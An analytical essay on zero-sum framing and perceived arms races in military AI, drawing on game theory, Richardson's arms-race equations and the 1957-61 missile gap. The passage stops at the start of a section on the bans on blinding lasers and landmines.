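# Zero-sum framing and the perceived AI race in military competition

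## Arms races, zero-sum thinking and limits on military AI

Zero-sum framing describes a competition as if any gain for one side were an equal loss for the other. It is common in arguments about military artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that refuse legal limits on the technology tend to argue that they use it responsibly while their rivals do not, and that a country which accepted limits would fall behind. These claims usually appear together, but a government can think a rival is reckless without thinking that whatever helps the rival hurts itself, and it can think the second without the first.

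In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US body, called the United States "uniquely situated" to lead international work on the risks of autonomous weapons, partly because of its clear policies and ethical principles. The commission saw "little evidence" that competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and it opposed a global ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission reasoned that a treaty would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons without changing what rival countries did, because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

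This is weaker than it sounds. Armed forces keep most of their procedures secret, so a lack of evidence that a rival is careful tells us little about whether it is careless. The same chapter also advised Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, an odd thing to want from governments whose word is worthless. (The commissioners could reply that a nuclear pledge asks less of Moscow and Beijing than a weapons ban would, which is fair, but then the emptiness depends on the pledge and not only on who makes it.)

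The fear of falling behind is often expressed on its own. "Speed wins", the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, wrote in an AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) treats the same fear as a general obstacle, because major states hesitate to commit themselves in case they lose "perceived competitive advantages" at a time when nobody knows how far military AI will shift the balance of power. The race that decision-makers perceive may differ a good deal from their rivals' actual capabilities and plans.

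### Military AI and the limits on offer

Military AI is mostly software, and much of it does not fire weapons. Targeting software sifts surveillance data and proposes people or places to strike. The best-known examples are "The Gospel" and "Lavender", which Israeli forces used in Gaza. Sweijs and Romansky cite them to show how hard it is for outsiders to tell how far a program influenced the choice of a target. Command systems help officers follow a battle and compare courses of action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that diplomats have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, but that the wider category of military AI has drawn growing attention only since 2023.

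A binding limit is a restriction that a state is legally obliged to keep, usually under a treaty or a protocol to one. The main candidate is a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons take place. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. A political commitment is a public pledge that isn't legally binding. The United States launched one in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced others.

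Political commitments are easier to get but also easier to ignore. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a government endorses a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour. They also report that critics of both the US declaration and the first REAIM call to action objected that neither defined "responsible AI". Supporters generally mean AI that follows the law of war and stays under human responsibility, with testing and oversight. Without an agreed definition, though, any government can call its own AI responsible and deny that a rival's is. It is also difficult for states to check that others are keeping an agreement, since a software update can change what a weapon does after the inspectors have left.

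### Arms race or security dilemma

An arms race is a rivalry in which each side builds up its weapons faster than usual because of what the other has or seems to have. Most scholars do not think AI competition as a whole fits that description. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, the main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. The same scholars accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. The defence analyst Paul Scharre doubts even this and thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his case, AI is too diffuse to be counted like weapons, and military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth rates that mark real arms races. Spending can change quickly, so that part of the argument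 needs regular checking.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of that idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which defines it as the situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. States can therefore all end up arming even if none of them is aggressive. Britain, for example, once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened other countries whether or not Britain intended it to.

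Jervis adds a point about empathy that explains much of the "we are responsible and they are not" claim. Suppose a government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. If the rival then objects or arms in response, the government sees no innocent reason for it and takes the reaction as proof of bad intent. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that a nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

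Governments can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a dangerous rival. British leaders in the 1930s, with the origins of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy. Jervis blames that sensitivity to the security dilemma for a policy that "helped destroy Europe". Showing that a government's fear fits the pattern of a security dilemma therefore doesn't refute the fear. Some rivals really are dangerous, so each case has to be examined.

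### Restraint as a matter of confidence

The reasoning can be stated precisely as a simple game in which two states each choose whether to arm or show restraint, without knowing what the other will do. In each box of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to "us" and the second is its value to the rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We arm | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

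The numbers are invented, but their order follows Jervis, who took it from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but none will wait for it unless he trusts the others to wait too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back.

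Whether we should restrain ourselves depends on how likely we think the rival is to do the same. Call that probability *p*. Restraint gives us 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 4*p*. Arming gives us 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 70 percent should hold back (2.8 against 2.7 for arming). At 60 percent it should arm (2.6 against 2.4 for restraint), even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

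The claim that a rival is irresponsible lowers *p*, the estimated probability that the other side will keep to the limit. Once a speaker persuades colleagues that *p* is below two thirds, arming is the sensible choice, even if the payoffs in the table are unchanged and nobody wants dominance. The claim can also be self-fulfilling. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices suspicions gives the others a reason to expect him to desert, and so a reason to desert first.

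The two-thirds threshold depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. If the payoff for doing so rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to one half. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about how dangerous restraining alone would be when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Arguments about whether a country can safely accept limits on military AI are often about the same question, though people seldom put it that way.

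States can also raise confidence through inspection and by breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side sees how the other behaves before it risks much. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this logic to an extreme case, a race between states to build superintelligent AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premise that such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival might therefore attack to stop the project, and that losing control of the system would threaten even the state that built it. Both sides would then be better off if neither raced than if both did, and each would race only if it believed the other would. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could avoid the race with a system of verification. This conclusion does not carry over directly to drones or targeting software, because they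 expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and most military AI is hard to distinguish from it.

### What zero-sum framing does to the choice

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Now let it subtract from that payoff a fraction *w* of whatever its rival gets. At *w* = 0 the rival's fortunes are irrelevant. At *w* = 1 every gain for the rival counts as an equal loss, which is zero-sum framing in its pure form. The values to "us" become:

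| Outcome | Formula | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1/4 | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 − 4*w* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| We arm alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 − 2*w* | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| We restrain alone | −3*w* | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

If the rival arms, arming gives us 2 − 2*w* and restraint gives −3*w*, so arming is better at every value of *w*. If the rival restrains itself, arming gives 3 and restraint gives 4 − 4*w*, so arming is better when *w* exceeds 1/4. Above that value we would arm whatever the rival did, even if we were certain that it would keep its word.

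For values of *w* between 1/4 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. A Dutch minister has also called the choice governments face on military AI a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance alone cannot solve the dilemma. Jervis notes that if the game is played once, the only rational response is to defect. If the two sides expect to play repeatedly, cheating can lose them later cooperation, and the problem becomes more like the stag hunt. A treaty with real penalties could have a similar effect.

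The gain from moving from mutual arming to mutual restraint is (4 − 4*w*) − (2 − 2*w*), or 2(1 − *w*). It shrinks steadily as *w* rises and reaches zero at *w* = 1, where both outcomes are worth 0. An agreement then has no value to either side, even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly, so a government that sincerely held the zero-sum view would have no reason to negotiate about verification.

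Smaller amounts of zero-sum thinking also matter, because they make the irresponsible-rival claim more effective. With *w* in the game, restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds (2 + *w*)/(3 − 3*w*). This threshold is two thirds when *w* is 0, about 78 percent when *w* is 0.1 and about 92 percent when it is 0.2. A government that is 80 percent sure that its rival will show restraint would restrain itself when *w* is 0 but arm when *w* is 0.2. A little of each claim can therefore have the same effect as a lot of either alone, which may be why speakers so rarely separate them.

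A state has good reason to mind when a rival gets more weapons, because they can be used against it. A *w* above zero is therefore not always an error. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco built a theory of international relations on this concern. His formula subtracts *k* times the rival's lead from a state's own payoff. It leads to the same choices as the version here when *w* equals *k*/(1 + *k*), so the threshold of 1/4 corresponds to a *k* of 1/3.

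Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found a flaw in Grieco's claim that states will turn down arrangements from which their partners gain more. Lieshout replied that a state has to compare an arrangement with what it would have otherwise, and may well accept a lopsided alliance if the alternative is destruction. Grieco's own formula also allows for lopsided bargains. In Lieshout's example, one state gets 25 and its partner 60, and with *k* at 0.7 the first state still comes out slightly ahead, at 0.5. The same holds for arms limits. If an enforceable treaty gave us 3.5 and our rival 4.5, we would prefer it to mutual arming for any *w* below 0.6. A rival's larger gain is therefore not enough to justify refusing a treaty, unless we also hold something close to the pure zero-sum view.

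The weight *w* also depends on who the other country is and what it seems to want, though zero-sum framing treats it as fixed. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, which amounts to a negative *w*.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an attempt to formalise the AI race, shows how easily a model can assume its conclusion. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's, and concludes that competition pushes every player below the safest level of caution. The formula resembles the one above, but it includes no benefit from safety, so a state that pauses loses out even when the rivalry coefficient is zero. The pressure to race in this model therefore comes at least as much from this omission as from rivalry.

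A government can also reach the same result without any weighting, by leaving one outcome out of the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concludes that building was better on balance, but it omits the possibility that neither would build.

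### What the model leaves out

A game with two players and four outcomes is a drastic simplification, and some specialists think it misleads. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, an article from 1983, argues that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma usually gives an adequate picture of conflict between states that have no authority above them. The game above also leaves out change over time, unlike Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, in which each side's arming responds to the other's. The game is best used to find out which assumptions a claim requires. Its thresholds are not measurements, because they depend on the payoffs chosen. If arming alone were worth 2 instead of 3, both thresholds would be one half.

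*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less if the underlying game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. This result is a reason not to read too much into the 1/4, which is low because arming alone (3) is worth nearly as much here as mutual restraint (4). Additional states can also make cooperation harder, because two rivals who would willingly restrain each other may both worry about a third that has signed no agreement. In military AI, many states could be that third.

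Governments also have domestic reasons to arm, such as the pressure from a military-industrial complex that Jervis mentions. If arming brings a government an extra 1.5 in jobs, contracts or support at home, arming alone is worth 4.5 and mutual arming 3.5. Arming is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even with *w* at zero and no fear involved. From outside, this government would look just like one driven by zero-sum thinking, and it might give the same speeches.

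The risk of accidents that harm both sides pushes the other way, toward restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes one way a race could cause such accidents, by speeding up the automation of warfare and leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. If this danger lowers each side's payoff by 1 when both arm, the confidence in the rival's restraint that a side needs before restraining itself falls from two thirds to one half. If the danger is large enough to make mutual arming worse for a side than restraining alone, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If arming alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the same danger would instead produce the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to frighten the other into backing down. Zero-sum framing obscures the danger because it counts a loss of 1 to both sides as a loss of only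 1 − *w* to each. At *w* = 1, a disaster that struck both equally would not count as a loss at all.

Finally, some limits are worth keeping even if the rival does not keep them. An army that refuses to field a targeting system until it has passed realistic tests may lose a few months, but it is less likely to shell its own troops. If restraining alone is worth more than 2 in the original game, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that arms. It would then be a mistake to abandon the limit because the rival is irresponsible, even if the rival is as irresponsible as its critics believe.

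### Questions to put to a case

A government could refuse for any of these motives, so its stated reason is not enough to establish why it did. Four questions help to distinguish the explanations.

1. What limit did someone propose? A ban on a whole class of weapons and a duty to test them have different payoffs, and a binding limit asks for more than a political commitment does.
2. What reason did the government give? Doubt that a rival would comply is a claim about *p*, and better verification could answer it. A refusal to let the rival gain anything is a claim about *w*, which inspectors cannot touch.
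3. Was the fear accurate? This means comparing what officials believed about the rival with what the rival had and planned, as far as later evidence allows, and keeping apart what they could have known at the time from what came out afterwards.
4. What else could explain the choice? The military value of the weapon, pressure at home, or a third country may account for it just as well. One useful check is whether the government kept to its position after the supposed threat had gone.

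## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. They called the expected shortfall the missile gap. The CIA has since declassified both its forecasts and its later count of Soviet ICBMs, so this fear can be checked against the facts unusually well. The case is more useful for understanding how a perceived race starts, and what happens to an arms programme when the perception turns out to be wrong, than for understanding why governments refuse limits, because no treaty on ICBMs was close to agreement.

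### From 500 missiles to four

The alarm began with two real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be running on a "crash" basis. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, considered their assessment the greatest overestimate of the period. According to his paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. An internal CIA chronology (1959) shows that a later revision changed the date for 500 missiles to 1962, or possibly 1961.

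The number 500 had an odd history. The journalist and historian Fred Kaplan tells it in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. In 1956 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within about five years, partly because Air Force analysts assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs and found that the batches were of five. The bomber forecast collapsed, and Air Force intelligence, on Kaplan's account, kept the 500 and changed the weapon. (He dates the first missile forecast slightly differently from Stoertz, but both describe a number with very little evidence behind it.)

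From 1960 the agencies forecast the number of missiles on launchers, because a missile in storage could not be fired at short notice. The table gives their main estimates and the armed services' dissents, mostly as reported in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

| Forecast of the Soviet ICBM force | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
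| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

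The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates of the Soviet missile force, though not necessarily through greater care. They competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force would have weakened the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles of its own. Kaplan writes that CIA and Air Force officials discounted the low estimates partly for this reason, so a reasonable suspicion of bias led them away from the best estimates available.

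The analysts could, to some extent, have known better at the time. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August it had seen 15, and it concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

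The analysts answered that a lack of evidence did not prove there were no missiles. This was partly fair, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. But if forecasters apply that rule strictly, no one can prove them wrong until the whole country has been searched. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, went further and argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

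The analysts could not have known that Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and to wait for better designs. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a clumsy weapon, with fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, still bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann recounts that Khrushchev explained the boasts to his son by saying that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

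US intelligence agencies corrected their estimates quickly once they had satellite photographs. In August 1960 the Corona satellite programme returned its first film, which gave more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Photo interpreters identified two ICBM complexes in satellite pictures taken that June and July, and as coverage spread they found that other suspected sites were either not missile sites or barely under construction. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

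### How the gap was used

President Eisenhower had reason to be sceptical of the missile gap. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the vanished bombers, and he knew what the U-2 had and had not photographed. But the flights were secret, so he could not use them to answer his critics. The few people allowed to see the better intelligence were reassured, while the public argument continued.

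One of those critics was Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 the two men told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six, but Lanphier knew from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable. He was right that six tests did not fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles, but he concluded that the test count was wrong, when the error was in the forecast.

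In January 1960 the new secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, announced that the estimates now described what the Soviet Union would probably build instead of what it could build. Thielmann thinks much of the gap came from comparing the most the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. The change was an improvement, but it looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to a joint hearing to explain why "the yardstick" had changed, and Parkinson and Potter describe the session as the roughest of the affair.

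John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his presidential campaign. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as saying, "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," and he blamed complacency and penny-pinching. He may well have believed it. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the Air Force's figures had leaked to Symington and from him to Kennedy, and that he himself learned they were wrong after about three weeks in office. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, some months before the Soviet Union. Thielmann finds that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

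### The build-up that went ahead anyway

In September 1961, the month US intelligence sharply cut its estimate of Soviet missiles, McNamara sent Kennedy his plans for the nuclear force in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers. The United States already had 42 ICBMs and another 80 missiles on Polaris submarines. He still recommended a total of 1,887 by mid-1967, including 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he listed the same numbers of Minuteman and Polaris launchers, although the missile gap, the programme's best-known justification, had disappeared six years earlier.

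Fear of Soviet missiles may still have played a part. McNamara wanted a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy both military targets and cities. He sized it against a projected 1,350 to 2,200 Soviet targets in 1967, including 450 to 1,300 ICBM sites, nearly all of them not yet built. He also wrote that the United States had "no intention" of letting itself be seriously outnumbered. But he thought that even if the Air Force's worst forecast came true, the two countries would each have about 850 ICBMs in 1964. His recommendations were therefore generous even under pessimistic assumptions.

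Pressure from the armed services is another part of the explanation. The Air Force and Navy asked for 3,569 missiles by 1967, almost twice the 1,887 McNamara recommended. His figure looks restrained compared with their request. He rejected the additional missiles as poor value, and he rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it would risk "the provocation of an arms race". Better intelligence may have helped him resist the services' demands, although nobody can say what he would have recommended without it.

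In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. In the same speech, which Time reprinted in *Our Real Strength*, he said the government had sped up Polaris deliveries and expanded Minuteman production.

The Soviet Union eventually built a large missile force. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that it would have 600 to 700 launchers by fiscal 1968. A defender of the American build-up could call this proof that McNamara's caution was justified, while a critic could say that the Soviets were catching up with a force the United States had planned when the Soviets had almost nothing. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their retreat in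 the Cuban crisis of 1962.

### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed a mathematical account of arms races in the 1930s. He let *x* stand for one country's armaments and *y* for its rival's, and wrote the speed at which each changes as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term *ky* means that we arm faster the more arms the rival has, and *k* measures how strongly we respond. The term *ax* is the burden of the arms we already have, in money and public patience, which slows us down. The term *g* covers everything that would make us arm even against an unarmed rival, including old grievances, ambition and pressure at home. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the rival's equivalents of *k*, *a* and *g*.

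If *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10, both speeds are zero when *x* = 10 + 0.5*y* and *y* = 10 + 0.5*x*. Arming therefore stops when both sides reach 20. Half of each arsenal is a reaction to the other side's, and the rest would exist anyway.

If our intelligence service overestimates the rival's force by a factor of 1.8, we respond to 1.8*y* instead of *y*, so our reaction coefficient is in effect 0.9. We settle at about 34.5 and the rival at about 27.3. The rival made no mistake, but it builds more in response to our larger force, so our false belief that it had more weapons leads it to acquire more. If both sides overestimate each other by a factor of 1.8, both settle at 100. If both overestimate by a factor of two, there is no equilibrium, because *x* would have to equal *x* + 10, and two equal rivals each add 10 units per period indefinitely. In general, the race settles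 only if *ab* is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients, and close to that boundary small errors have very large effects.

The missile gap supports only part of the lesson that accurate information calms a race. With the numbers above, a fourfold overestimate by one side is enough to remove the equilibrium, and the forecast of February 1960 was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. Yet American planners chose a ceiling and kept to it. The equations also imply that a country that discovers its mistake will shrink its arsenal, from 34.5 back to 20 in the example, but McNamara's plan went ahead. One reading is that *g* mattered more than *ky*, meaning that the United States would have built a large force against almost any Soviet Union. Another is that planners respond to the weapons they expect six years ahead, which Richardson's equations leave out.

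The wider evidence for the model is also mixed. Richardson got a very good fit for the rival European alliances before 1914, but from only four yearly changes in spending. Later studies of American and Soviet budgets often found that each country's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's spending. Spending is also a poor measure of threat, and the coefficients may change when governments do. McNamara still found the basic idea useful. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) summarises the 1967 speech in which he warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He said a heavy American missile defence would lead the Soviets to add enough missiles to cancel it out.

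### When knowing more is dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams with some level of capability compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe, which is close to pure zero-sum framing.

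If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*, the follower can win only by setting its safety level more than *d* below the leader's. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, winning gives the follower a chance of a safe outcome just under *s* − *d* at best, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The follower will take the risk if *s* − *d* is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 40 percent if the lead is 0.6 and 90 percent if it is 0.1.

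If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has less reason to cut corners, because doing so may not change who wins. When *e* = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. When both teams know all capabilities, the chance averages about 67 percent. This knowledge lowers the risk if one team leads by more than 0.5, but that happens in only a quarter of cases, and more often the teams learn that they are nearly level.

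The two models differ mainly in how they treat ignorance. In the Richardson example, each side overestimates what the other has, so learning the truth is always reassuring. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams are uncertain but unbiased, so the truth can be good or bad news. Richardson's countries respond to how much the rival has, and neither wins outright, while the AI teams compete for a single prize, which even a tiny lead is enough to win. The harm comes from more weapons in Richardson's model and from fewer precautions in the AI model.

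Satellites revealed a large American lead in 1961, which should have been calming in either model. For AI, information about capability and information about conduct can have opposite effects. An inspection that showed two rivals to be neck and neck might make both less careful, while one that let each confirm the other's precautions could give both the confidence they need to exercise restraint in the assurance game. People who call for "transparency" should therefore say which kind of information they mean.

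### Is military AI an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published in the Texas National Security Review, Paul Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which an arms race involves abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, driven by their rivalry rather than domestic forces. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China have the kind of rivalry the definition requires, but argues that their spending does not meet it. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent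 and spoke of an "adoption competition" between military organisations.

The conclusion may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it, because Wallace's test concerns growth, and an item that is 1 percent of a budget can still be doubling every two years. The US budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of a defence total of roughly $1.01 trillion. This isn't directly comparable with the $5 billion of 2020, which covers AI research, because the newer figure includes buying drones and uncrewed boats, some of which contain little AI. If the two were comparable, they would imply growth of about 18 percent a year before inflation, well within the range of an arms race.

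Wallace had total military budgets in mind, and these lead to a different conclusion. The 2026 request raised American defence spending by about 13 percent, partly through a one-off bill, while China's official military budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. Only the United States passed the 10 percent mark, for one year and for reasons that went well beyond AI, so this is not yet an arms race by Wallace's standard. China publishes no figure for military AI spending that would allow the same test for AI alone.

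Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, takes the other side and looks at weapons instead of budgets. He reports that Ukraine already makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects to produce ten million in 2026. Chinese manufacturers should make 8 to 15 million. The Pentagon's December 2025 plan aimed for 300,000 by 2027, and the US Navy's first carrier-based drone was cleared for low-rate production only in May 2026. Scharre's article predates nearly all of these figures.

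The drone figures are better evidence of a race between Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, than of one between the United States and China. Ferguson's main complaint is that Washington has failed to respond, and a race requires both sides to compete. His Chinese total also appears to cover the whole drone industry, much of which serves civilian customers. The missile gap began with estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, and this total similarly shows what China could build for a war. It is much weaker evidence of what China's forces have fielded or how much AI the drones carry.

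Part of the disagreement is about words. Scharre accepts that the competition resembles an arms race in the biological sense, where predator and prey each get faster and neither gains. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if its rivals' fully automated weapons made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side could keep automating to keep up with the other and end up with less control over its own forces, without its budget growing abnormally. A country can also cut corners without pressure from a rival. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

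### Who is ahead

Estimates of who leads in AI depend heavily on what one counts. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants", but it judges that the mixed data point to an American lead. For example, the United States has twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China. Ferguson considers China better at making drones and controlling swarms, and the United States stronger in its AI industry. He thinks Ukraine has the best battlefield data for training military AI, while China has very little because it has not fought a war since 1979. These judgments are compatible, but they don't produce a single ranking.

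Talk of a race has nevertheless become common in American politics. Lawfare reports that politicians use it to argue against regulating AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The race to superintelligence is separate from the competition to field military AI, so evidence about one shouldn't be used to settle questions about the other.

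Outsiders cannot currently measure several of the most important quantities. Military AI spending is scattered through programmes for aircraft, intelligence and logistics, and much of the underlying research is commercial. Counting a country's drones does not show how many can pick a target without an operator, or how often they pick the wrong one. Performance in a test may not carry over to a battlefield where the enemy is jamming signals and laying decoys. Even the armed force that owns a system may not know these things until it fights.

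Analysts could disprove the missile gap because they mainly needed to know the number of launchers, and SS-6 launch sites were large enough to photograph from orbit. Satellite images can still show how many drone factories and data centres a rival has, but not which software a drone is running. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's military AI could therefore last much longer than belief in the missile gap, which lasted four years.

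## Blinding lasers and landmines: limits kept and limits abandoned

Unlike the missile gap, during which no treaty on ICBMs was close to agreement, two later cases can show when a distrustful government will accept a limit on its weapons. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and in 1997 many of them agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The laser ban has held so far without inspections, but five European countries left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing the danger from Russia.

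### The ban on blinding lasers

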